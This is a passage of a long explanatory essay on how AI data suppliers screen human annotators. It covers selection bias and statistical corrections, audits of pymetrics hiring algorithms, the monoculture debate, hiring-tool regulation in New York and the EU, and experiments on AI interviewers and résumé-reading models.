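A supplier learns how well people work only if it hires them, a difficulty known as the *selective labels* problem. Suppose 360 of the 400 raters it hires do good work. That 90 percent success rate could come from an excellent screen or a useless one. The supplier's records are consistent with any share of suitable applicants from 3.6 percent, if none of the 9,600 rejected applicants would have done good work, to 99.6 percent, if all of them would have.

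A supplier's records also show when it has hired a careless rater, because complaints and rework follow, but not when it has turned away an excellent one. A supplier that adjusts its screen in response to the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to tighten it.

Retraining the screen on past hires doesn't solve this. If people who pause before answering have never passed the interview, the data include no one whose work could show that pausing is harmless. Human discretion can also distort the data. A recruiter might occasionally overrule a low score after seeing an impressive portfolio. If those people do well, the low scorers in the records look like good hires, and a program that can't see the portfolios may learn to ignore low scores.

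### Several stages in a row

Applicants go through several screens, and some also screen themselves out, as Katya did when she first closed the tab on Mercor's AI interviewer.

For averages, the shifts simply add up. If the people who apply are already 0.1 standard deviations stricter than the target population, a screen that adds 0.215 leaves the pool 0.315 above it. For a yes-or-no trait, it is easier to work with odds, which multiply:

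odds in the final pool = odds at the start × ratio of the two groups' pass rates at each stage

In the worked example, 4.7 percent of the stricter half of applicants pass the interview, compared with 3.3 percent of the more lenient half. Stricter raters therefore outnumber lenient ones 1.41 to 1 among those who pass, and make up about 58.5 percent of the pool. Those who pass might then take a test whose answer key comes from a strict developer. If 90 percent of the stricter raters pass it but only 70 percent of the lenient ones do, the ratio rises to 1.82 to 1 and the stricter share to 64.5 percent.

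Several mild filters in a row can have a large combined effect, even though someone reviewing any one of them might see little to worry about. If one group passes each of four stages at 80 percent of the other group's rate, the ratio of its members to the other group's falls to 0.41 of what it was. A group that made up half of the applicants would then make up 29 percent of the pool.

One stage of selection can also cancel the effect of another. Reading abusive posts all day might wear down the stricter raters in the pool left after the interview, so that half of them stay while 70 percent of the lenient raters do. The stricter raters would then fall back to almost exactly 50 percent of the pool, matching their share of the applicants. But the strict raters who remain are probably those who can read abuse without much distress, and they may rate it differently from the ones who quit. Munafò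 and colleagues note that people dropping out over time can bias a sample in the same way as the original selection.

Multiplying the pass rates from each stage gives the right total only if each rate comes from people who reached that stage. Rates measured on unscreened volunteers may not apply to people who have already passed a résumé check and an interview, so multiplying rates from separate studies could give the wrong total.

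### Weighting people by their chance of getting in

Statisticians have two standard ways to correct for selection after data are collected. One, *inverse-probability weighting*, multiplies each person's contribution by the inverse of their probability of selection. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* gives the example of people with a 25 percent chance of selection, who each count four times because three similar people are missing for every one in the data.

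This method recovers the original numbers exactly in the example of the offensive word. The pool contained 12 objectors, who each had a 30 percent chance of getting in, and 54 other people, who each had a 90 percent chance. Dividing 12 by 0.3 gives 40 objectors, and dividing 54 by 0.9 gives 60 others.

Weighting fails completely for the 4 percent cutoff. The method requires every kind of person in the target population to have some chance of getting in, a condition called *positivity*. An applicant with an average score had no chance, so the pool has no one like that to count more heavily. The 400 who passed were certain to pass given their scores, so each gets a weight of 1 and the average stays at 0.215. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* points out that a larger sample can't fix this kind of gap. Automated screens with fixed cutoffs are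 therefore among the worst cases for weighting, and a little randomness in who gets in would make them much easier to correct.

The developer could estimate each person's chance of passing from their age, education and country instead of their score. Each group defined by these traits probably has some members in the pool. But this method assumes that among people of the same age, education and country, passing is unrelated to strictness. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the statistician Donald Rubin's term for selection that violates this assumption, *non-ignorable*, which means that the chance of observing a value depends on the values that are missing. If the interview score still correlates 0.1 with strictness within each group, most of the shift remains after weighting by group.

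The weights also require data about the missing people, and *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that researchers often don't have it. A supplier may still have its rejected applicants' résumés, but an AI laboratory that buys the finished ratings may not, and neither knows much about people who abandoned the application.

Weighting may not fully correct selection bias, even when the selection probabilities are known. *Non-random sampling leads to biased estimates of transcriptome association* reports a simulation of a genetic analysis in which selection produced an average bias of 73.6 percent. Weighting with the true selection probabilities reduced the bias to 24.4 percent, while weighting with estimated ones reduced it only to 44.5 percent. These figures are specific to one genetic method and won't carry over to annotators, but a developer would nearly always have to estimate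 the probabilities.

### Heckman's correction

In 1979, the economist James Heckman proposed a method for the harder case, in which selection depends on the trait even after accounting for everything on record. It uses one equation for whether a person is selected and another for the outcome, here strictness. Both equations include recorded characteristics and unrecorded influences. Heckman assumed that the unrecorded influences in the two equations jointly follow a normal distribution.

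Under that assumption, the bias for each person equals a constant times the ratio used in the cutoff formula, which is the height of the bell curve divided by the person's chance of passing. In the two-step version, the analyst first uses data on all applicants to estimate each person's chance of passing and calculate the ratio. The analyst then runs a regression that predicts strictness among the people who passed, with the ratio as an additional predictor. The regression attributes the part of strictness that came from selection to the ratio.

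This works best with a variable that affects who gets in but has no connection to the outcome, known as an *exclusion restriction*. The number of vacancies could be one. Suppose the supplier admits 4 percent of applicants in a slow month and 20 percent in a busy one, and the same sort of people apply in both. Those admitted have an average strictness of 0.215 in the slow month and 0.140 in the busy one, and their average scores are 2.15 and 1.40. If everyone got in, the average score would be zero, and a straight line through the two points gives an average strictness of zero there. This is the correct average for all applicants, and the analyst found it without measuring the strictness of anyone who was rejected.

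The correction makes the average less precise. With 10,000 applicants in each month, the two pools contain 2,400 raters, but the corrected average is only about as reliable as one from a random sample of 80 people. That is still much better than a sample of 22. A supplier that records its changing cutoffs might be able to make this correction, provided busy months don't attract different applicants.

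Without an exclusion restriction, the method depends entirely on the exact shape of the bell curve. The ratio may then be so similar to a combination of the other predictors that the regression can't separate them. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that estimates from Heckman's model can then be poor, and proposes models that relax his assumptions without requiring the extra variable.

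Many researchers have used the original method anyway. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, examined 165 papers in leading business strategy and organization journals and found that only 54 claimed a valid exclusion restriction. In their simulations, Heckman's method without one was often less reliable than ordinary regression with no correction. *Foul or Fair?*, an overview of earlier simulations, likewise recommends ordinary regression on the selected sample when the predictors overlap too much. A developer with no exclusion restriction may be better off reporting the uncorrected average with a warning.

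### When selection does no harm

If a trait is unrelated to the chance of getting in, the covariance is zero and the average doesn't change. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* similarly confirms that an estimate of the relationship between two variables is unbiased when selection is unrelated to either, though it is less precise because the sample is smaller. The 400 raters might like short answers as much as other applicants do. On that question they would be worth 400 people, while on offensive speech they are worth 22. Meng makes the general point that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

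A screen that turns away equal numbers of the strictest and the most lenient applicants doesn't move the average, but it removes the people most likely to disagree with each other. A developer that used the remaining pool to measure how divided a community is would underestimate the division.

Selection is also harmless, and even useful, when the developer only wants skill. Suppose the interview score correlates 0.5 with the ability to check drug doses. The top 4 percent will average 1.08 standard deviations above the applicant mean in that ability, and about 89 percent of them will be better at it than the average applicant. The developer has no reason to weight the data back toward people who get doses wrong. If the 400 only check doses, their strictness about offensive speech makes no difference. It does matter if they give each answer a single overall rating, or if their next batch of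 tasks includes jokes.

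## What audits of hiring algorithms have found

Companies that supply annotators publish little about whom their screens reject, but researchers have studied in detail one similar system that employers use to fill ordinary jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, scored all the applications and shared its data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

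### Hiring people who play like the current staff

Pymetrics has applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that it designed to measure traits such as planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 people who already do the job from random players in its own database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for how closely their play resembles the employees', and recommends anyone who scores above 0.5.

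A typical position attracts about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read, so Bommasani and colleagues count applicants the models don't recommend as rejected. By this measure, the models reject an average of 41.8 percent of applications.

When an employer chooses its best workers as the examples, the model learns whatever sets them apart from other players, whether or not it helps them do the job.

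Suppose an AI laboratory trained such a model on its existing annotators, 70 percent of whom play a certain game quickly, compared with 40 percent of the players in the database. This example is an inference, because the study didn't cover annotators. A model that used only playing speed, and was trained on equal numbers from both groups, would give quick players a score of 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40) = 0.64 and slow players 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.33. With a cutoff of 0.5, every quick player would pass and every slow one would fail, so all the new annotators would be quick, compared with 70 percent of the existing ones.

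Real models combine many features, so the effect would be less extreme, but a screen like this can still exaggerate a peculiarity of the current staff. If the annotators were quick only because the laboratory had dropped people who exceeded their time limits, the new model would make speed a requirement for new annotators.

### Pooled audits and separate audits

US agencies compare groups by their *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants who pass a screen. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces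 US law against job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a low ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

Small groups can fall below 0.8 by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also required the difference to be statistically significant, using

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in those groups, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. If 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women passed, the impact ratio would be 0.78 but z would be 1.57. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 4.95.

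Pymetrics had published an audit that pooled all its applications and found no group below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled theirs. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and pooling can hide large differences.

Suppose equal numbers of Black and White people apply for a warehouse job and for a finance job. The warehouse model recommends 60 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of White applicants, while the finance model recommends 40 percent and 55 percent. Across both jobs, the rates are 50 and 52.5 percent, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.95, but for the finance job alone it is 0.73.

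The researchers found this kind of pattern when they tested each position with at least 30 applicants from a group:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |

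The last column includes a correction for the false alarms that hundreds of tests produce. Without that correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6 percent. Black applicants sent 25.9 percent of their applications to positions with adverse impact. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed. Very few positions showed adverse impact by sex.

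Sorting the positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. Architecture and engineering was the only field where the overall ratio fell below 0.8, to 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. If a supplier of annotators published one pass rate for all its projects, it could similarly hide that a group is readily admitted to general rating work but rarely to legal or medical work.

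The models never receive an applicant's name or race, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suspects behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. In an interview with Smith (2026), published as *Q&A*, she mentioned a balloon-popping game that measures how much risk players will accept, and said risk looks different to someone living in poverty. She also thinks the employees who served as examples probably weren't very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

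About 60 percent of applicants didn't state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted adverse impact, partly because they had to leave out positions with too few answers. But people who state their race may pass at different rates from those who don't, which could make the estimates too high or too low.

Screens that satisfy the four-fifths rule can still change a pool considerably. In the previous section's example, four mild filters each satisfy the rule, but together they cut a group's share of the pool from 50 to 29 percent.

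### Rejected everywhere

The researchers also looked at *systemic rejection*, in which a person fails to get a recommendation for any position they apply to. Some people will be this unlucky by chance. If the positions decided independently, the probability of failing at all k of them would be

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

where each s is one position's selection rate. With the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent at every position, this comes to about 3 percent for four applications and 0.02 percent for ten. The researchers used the actual rates of the positions that people chose, and systemic rejection was more common than this baseline predicted. It affected 10 percent of the people who applied to four positions and 4 percent of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4 percent amounts to about 20 individuals. But 35,712 people applied to four,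 and the excess appeared at every number of applications.

One likely reason is that the models share data. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days, so one poor result can count against them for most of a year. The researchers also found 42 models that were used by more than one employer. Applicants were rarely scored by the same model twice, but those who were got the same score both times.

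For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used data from an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US employers. In that data, the independence baseline predicted that 57.7 percent of applicants who tried two positions would hear back from neither, close to the actual figure of 58.2 percent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may come from having a single provider assess everyone.

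The comparison supports this only weakly. The invented résumés were meant to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on which to reject. Real applicants differ in quality, and ten employers who judged them independently and well would all tend to reject an unqualified person. That would also produce more systemic rejection than the baseline predicts. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on systemic rejection, but not their finding on adverse impact.

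People might also fail everywhere because they apply for unsuitable jobs. To check, the researchers had pymetrics run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 applicants. None of them failed every model, and the least successful passed 52, or 11 percent.

Since nobody applies for every job, they also simulated a more realistic search, in which people applied to a random selection of models connected to the ones they had actually faced. Two models were connected if at least one applicant had faced both. Each person had to submit 25 applications before the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing the screen only put an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications.

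The study can't show whether high scorers do better work, because employers seldom see the work of people they reject (the selective labels problem). Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through and see how they do. The data also come from one vendor's games and end in 2022, so they don't cover interviews by language models.

### The argument over monoculture

An *algorithmic monoculture* exists when many organizations make decisions with the same or similar algorithms. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on the pymetrics study, and several co-authors have argued that it can shut people out of work. If one employer's algorithm wrongly rejects you, you can normally apply to another employer, but that doesn't help if they all use the same algorithm. Creel proposes that employers add some randomness to their screening.

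Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many jobs there are. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job however the firms choose. Being rejected by one firm doesn't mean being rejected by all, because once the top candidate has taken a job, the runner-up is the best person available to the next firm. Separate algorithms can also leave out good people, including someone whom every firm ranks second.

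The disagreement is partly about what to count. Bommasani and colleagues count people whose applications no recruiter is likely to read, while Hedden and Raghavan count people who end up without a job. A shared screen could keep more people from reaching a recruiter without increasing unemployment.

Monoculture can still change who gets hired. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, employers who all use the same one are guaranteed to leave out a whole group, while employers who use different ones might hire someone from each group. Hedden and Raghavan show that without such extreme bias, using separate algorithms can be riskier. They also think that discrimination is easier to find and correct when a single algorithm makes the decisions.

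They take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan had earlier modeled two firms that can each use their own ranking of candidates or a more accurate shared one. Each firm can be better off with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet together they may hire worse people than if both had used their own, because two independent rankings contain more information than one.

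Hedden and Raghavan answer that different employers make many of the same mistakes anyway. The separate rankings could also be averaged into an "ensemble". In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble picked the best people, separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking did worse. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building an ensemble may be impractical.

The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If it always picks whoever looks best, it may never correct an early underestimate of someone. Separate algorithms make different early mistakes, so one of them may select that person. The problem is smaller in hiring, because most people can't take two full-time jobs, so firms must try candidates further down the list. But in Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of repeated rounds of hiring, separate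 algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one.

### When AI developers share suppliers

Neither side of the monoculture debate has studied the case where several AI developers hire annotators through the same few suppliers, but some of the arguments also apply there.

The defense of monoculture relies on people holding one job at a time, and annotators often hold several. The screenwriter mentioned earlier was hired for seven projects on four platforms in three months. Someone who scores well can therefore help train several developers' models, and those developers don't need to turn to lower-scoring people until that person has no hours left. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would probably exclude more people where one person can be selected repeatedly, as when the same actor wins every film award.

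For AI models, it also matters whose judgments are missing. Suppose five developers use unrelated screens, each of which typically shifts the raters' average strictness about offensive speech by 0.2 standard deviations in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, so the average across the five pools is off by about 0.2/√5, or 0.09. If the developers share one screen instead, all five pools are off by the same 0.2. Someone who compared the five developers' chatbots might take their agreement as a sign that they were right.

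Developers that share a supplier may still get different pools of annotators, since they set different requirements, and they can write their own instructions. A supplier that found a fault in its screen could also correct it for every customer at once. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to reward firms that find good people whom others overlook. That seems less likely here, because a developer that never sees rejected applicants' work can't easily tell that it is missing anyone.

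### What the law requires auditors to measure

New York City began enforcing its *Local Law 144 of 2021* in July 2023. The law lets employers use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Auditors calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, they use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of selection rates.

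The law doesn't require employers to act on a bad audit result, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers may also rely on an audit that combines data from several companies and job types. Combining data this way concealed the disparities at pymetrics.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. These covered only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Just over half of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83 percent were missing the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated that in the worst case, where everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28 percent. Some audits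 tested tools on scores from a random number generator instead of on real applicants.

The scarcity of audits doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues named this problem in *Null Compliance* (2024). The New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency has since become more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

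The European Union's AI Act classifies many hiring systems as high-risk. New obligations for their developers and users were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This might help auditors who don't know applicants' race.

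An audit of impact ratios tests whether a screen is fair to applicants, but doesn't examine the work of the people who pass. In the earlier example, a screen admitted 90 percent of people who tolerated a certain word and 30 percent of those who objected to it. The objectors' impact ratio is 0.33, but New York's law doesn't require that figure because it covers only race and sex. If objectors were equally common in every racial group and both sexes, and the screen treated people alike in every other way, every ratio in the audit would be 1. Conversely, a screen could fail the four-fifths rule without affecting a model, if the groups it treated differently would have rated answers in the same way.

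### Whether these laws cover annotators

New York's law probably doesn't cover most people who train AI. It applies to candidates for employment and employees seeking promotion, and the city's guidance doesn't mention contractors. Remote jobs count only if they are associated with an office in the city or if an employment agency located there uses the tool. The law therefore usually wouldn't cover an annotator who works from home for a supplier in another state.

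The guidance also exempts software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people haven't applied for a specific position. That exemption might cover Mercor's practice of considering people for new roles based on earlier tests. The law doesn't apply to software that decides whom to drop from a project.

The EU's rules look broader. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes "access to self-employment" as well as employment. It covers systems that filter applications, monitor performance, assign tasks according to people's behavior or help to end "work-related contractual relationships". This wording appears to cover contractors, both when a supplier selects annotators and when it removes them. Lewis Silkin cautions that not every AI system used in employment counts as high-risk, so some suppliers may argue that theirs doesn't.

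## Language models as interviewers and resume readers

The pymetrics models scored how applicants played games. Many suppliers of annotators instead use language models. These can read a résumé, hold a conversation about it and write a report for a recruiter. One of these suppliers, micro1, also recruits software engineers. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments on micro1's AI interviewer. Two of the paper's four authors work at micro1, and the company keeps the interviewer's prompts and scoring rules secret.

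### Two experiments at micro1

In the larger experiment, 34,493 people applied for one job as a junior frontend engineer. The researchers randomly assigned 8,957 of them to a conventional route, where a recruiter saw each résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. The other 25,536 first received an invitation to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. The program asked about three programming skills, adapted its follow-up questions to the answers and set a short coding task. It then rated each skill on a four-point scale from "not familiar" to "senior", and the recruiter saw these ratings along with the résumé. Each route sent 35 finalists to a hiring manager, who didn't know which route each finalist had taken.

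Counting no-shows as failures, 19 of the 35 finalists from the AI route passed (54 percent), compared with 12 of the 35 from the conventional route (34 percent). The 20-point gap has a standard error of 11.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point loss to a 43-point gain. When the researchers randomly shuffled the finalists between the two routes, a gap this large appeared about 15 percent of the time. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raised the estimate to 26 points and made chance a less likely explanation.

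The AI route also started with almost three times as many applicants, and the best 35 people in a large pool tend to be better than the best 35 in a small one. In a simulation by Aka and colleagues, the larger pool accounted for 4.5 points of the gap under one assumption about applicants' quality and none of it under another.

About 6,400 people completed the AI interview, and 287 of them passed the platform's screening. Passing required, among other things, at least mid-level ratings in all three skills, two years of relevant experience and an acceptable score from anti-cheating software. Recruiters could choose anyone, but they concentrated on these 287, who made up 1.1 percent of the people invited. This fits the earlier suspicion that automatic scores account for most rejections even when a person makes the final choice.

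The smaller experiment gives stronger evidence, because everyone in it had already completed the AI interview. Aka and colleagues randomly divided 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs between recruiters who saw the interview report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and its score. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46 percent passed the blind interview, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted without it, a gap of 17.5 points with a standard error of 8.5. Recruiters with the report chose applicants with lower résumé scores, but these applicants were about twice as likely to have at least mid-level ratings in every skill.

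Both experiments used another interview as the final test and didn't track anyone after they were hired. Part of the gain could therefore come from candidates who are good at interviews doing well in both. The hiring managers were specialists in the field, so this is less of a worry for engineers than it would be for annotators, whose work is mostly written and done alone.

Such interviews may also be less useful for assessing experts. Aka and colleagues used records of 4,372 earlier candidates to predict who had passed the final interview, and measured how often their model scored a candidate who passed higher than one who failed. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Adding the AI ratings to the résumé data raised the model's accuracy from 62 to 79 percent for junior jobs and from 78 to 86 percent for other jobs. An experienced lawyer's résumé already contains a lot of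 evidence, so a supplier recruiting lawyers should expect less than a 20-point improvement.

### Claimed skills and who gains

The job required React, JavaScript and CSS. About 21 percent of the people who completed the interview had listed at least one of these on their résumé and then received the lowest rating for it, and 7.5 percent had listed all three and received the lowest rating for each. A check of 720 earlier candidates for various roles gave almost the same overall figure, 21.6 percent.

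To test these ratings, Aka and colleagues hired an outside developer to read 60 interview transcripts and judge whether each person had shown any ability in each skill. The developer agreed with the AI in 96 percent of 180 judgments, and the AI was more lenient in all seven disagreements. This is good evidence that the model reads transcripts accurately, but it doesn't show whether a nervous applicant knew more than came out in the interview, since the developer and the model judged the same transcripts.

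The AI interview favored people with less impressive credentials. The researchers ranked applicants by interview score and by résumé score, then compared the third who rose most in the interview ranking with the third who fell most. Those who rose were 24 years old on average, with 2.7 years of experience, while those who fell were 27, with 5.6 years. Those who rose were also less likely to have a master's degree. Some of this difference arises because a person near the top of the résumé ranking has little room to rise. But a supplier that replaced résumé scores with interview scores would probably get a younger pool, along with any differences in judgment that come with age.

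micro1 calls its interviews fairer than résumés. The experiments mainly tested whether they were more informative, and did not compare pass rates by race.

### Who turns the interview down

About three-quarters of the people micro1 invited did not complete the interview. Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out, and the chance of dropping out rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points with each additional year of experience. People with a bachelor's degree were slightly more likely to finish. Together, the recorded characteristics explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who dropped out.

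A better clue came from LinkedIn, where Aka and colleagues looked up 3,641 of the applicants five months later. Of those who had completed the interview, 22 percent reported a new job, compared with 16 percent of those who hadn't. Even people who failed the interview reported new jobs more often than people who skipped it. The researchers think that finishing the interview reflects how hard someone is looking for work. Any drop-out changes who is left in the pool, and this kind would favor annotators who need the money over specialists who are mildly curious about the work. The interviews also shift work onto applicants, who spent about 4,170 hours in them to save recruiters an estimated 78 hours.

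The conventional route had no interview at this stage, so the experiment can't show how many people would have turned up to talk to a human. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning more than 3,000 US applicants for technology jobs to a live online interview, a one-way interview in which they recorded their answers, or no interview. The live interview reduced the share who continued by 17 percentage points, and the recorded one reduced it by 45. These figures imply that about 85 percent continued with no interview, 68 percent with a live one and 40 percent with a recorded one, although only 94 people were in the live group.

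The recorded interview put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people, Avery and colleagues found two likely reasons. People thought the recorded format was less fair, and they assumed that a company using it had invited more applicants.

### Voice interviews in the Philippines

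Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 67,056 applications for call-center jobs in the Philippines to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Of the applicants given the choice, 78 percent picked the AI, which could usually talk to them sooner. They scored slightly lower on language and analytical tests than those who picked a human. Among the applicants assigned to the AI, 5 percent ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical problems affected another 7 percent.

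These results are compatible with the high drop-out at micro1. The Filipino applicants chose between two interviews, while micro1's applicants could take one interview or skip it and apply elsewhere. The voice agent also held a conversation with applicants, unlike the recorded format that Avery and colleagues tested.

Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision. They offered jobs to 9.73 percent of applicants assigned to the AI interviewer and 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. Of all applicants, 5.42 percent in the AI group and 4.62 percent in the human group were still in the job a month after starting. The AI covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, and human recruiters in a quarter of theirs. Recruiters may also have judged the AI's interviews differently because they knew who had conducted each one. They scored the AI's interviews higher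 but gave those scores less weight and the language test more.

The extra hires don't seem to have been worse. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that hired workers' productivity didn't decline. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the experiment ended.

Jabarian and Henkel replaced a human interviewer with an AI one, whereas micro1 added an AI interview where there had been none. A person made the final decision in both cases. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the Philippine evidence "does not validate autonomous selection across occupations". Jabarian suggests in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI currently suits structured jobs with many applicants. Recruiting general raters fits that description better than recruiting physicians to write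 rubrics.

### Accents, transcripts and hesitation

An AI interviewer of this kind turns speech into text before a language model processes it, so the model may judge a person on words they didn't say. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested how errors in automatic subtitles affect human viewers. Viewers rated both the speaker and the talk lower when the subtitles contained errors, and the penalty was the same for speakers with and without a standard American accent. But the paper cites earlier research in which transcripts of video interviews contained more errors for people with non-standard accents, so those people would be rated lower more often.

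The Philippine experiment can't settle how much this matters in hiring. Jabarian and Henkel note that the Philippine accent is close to a typical American one, which is one reason US companies place call centers there.

*Invisible Filters* (2025) had language models score transcripts of practice interviews by job seekers in the United Kingdom and India. The UK group scored higher on every measure. Most of the transcription errors involved names, so they probably don't explain the whole difference. The gap is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure bias, because the study had no scores from human experts to compare with and the two groups may have differed in how well they answered.

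Newer speech models process sound directly, without a transcript. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), such models replied to people with different accents, and another model judged how helpful the replies were. Average scores didn't differ significantly by accent. In direct comparisons, though, replies to people with Eastern European accents won only 31.6 percent of the time and lost to replies for every other accent. A third method, which identified the best and worst reply in each group, found no significant differences. Any effect is probably small, and in an interview it might appear as less useful follow-up questions.

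Every model tested in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave lower ratings to interview answers with hedging language, while about half showed no significant bias against signs of an accent. The hedging penalty may also have more effect than accent bias on what a trained model learns. An expert who says "I think" about an uncertain diagnosis is being accurate, and a screen that rejects such people would leave a pool that writes more confident demonstrations. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators miss more factual errors in assertive answers. Nobody in these studies trained a model on demonstrations from such a pool, so the effect on what models learn is an inference.

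Disability has received less attention in these experiments. Aka and colleagues recorded applicants' age, gender, education and country, but not whether they had a disability. An automated interviewer that cuts in after a long silence, as Mercor's may, would disadvantage someone who stutters, and speech recognition software may mistranscribe repeated sounds.

### Race and gender when models read résumés

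Auditors can test a résumé reader by keeping the qualifications fixed and changing the name or other signs of identity. In 2025, An, Huang, Lin and Tai did this with about 361,000 résumés and five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar qualifications, and lower scores to Black men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

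A year earlier, Wilson and Caliskan had found the opposite pattern for gender. They tested models that convert text into numbers and measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. These models favored names associated with White people in 85 percent of tests, and women's names in only 11 percent. In both studies, Black men were at a disadvantage. The results for women may differ because the studies tested different kinds of model. Developers train chat models on human preferences and often try to remove bias from them, while a matching model mostly reflects which words appear together in its training text.

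A difference of 1 to 3 points is easy to miss. If 50 percent of one group and 48 percent of another pass, the impact ratio is 0.96, well within the four-fifths rule. At a strict cutoff that admits only a few percent of applicants, the same gap would be very large relative to the pass rates, though the gap would probably shrink as well.

Avery and colleagues compared a commercial AI tool with human recruiters who scored the same 1,019 interviews. The tool gave women and applicants from underrepresented racial minorities, who were mainly Black and Hispanic, higher scores than the recruiters did. A shortlist based on its scores would have had a share of women over 10 percentage points higher and a share of minority applicants over 7 points higher. At this company, the tool's scoring would have partly offset the loss of women deterred by the recorded interview.

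The tool's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would have a job a year later and how senior it would be. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended heavily on each person's first answer. But most Fortune 100 companies use this tool, so it may have screened some applicants again at other employers, in which case its scores would partly be predicting its own later decisions.

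None of these audits covers the people who rate chatbots. The audits' results also differ enough that a supplier can't assume its screen favors or harms a particular group, and would have to test its own model on its own applicants.

### Models that prefer their own writing

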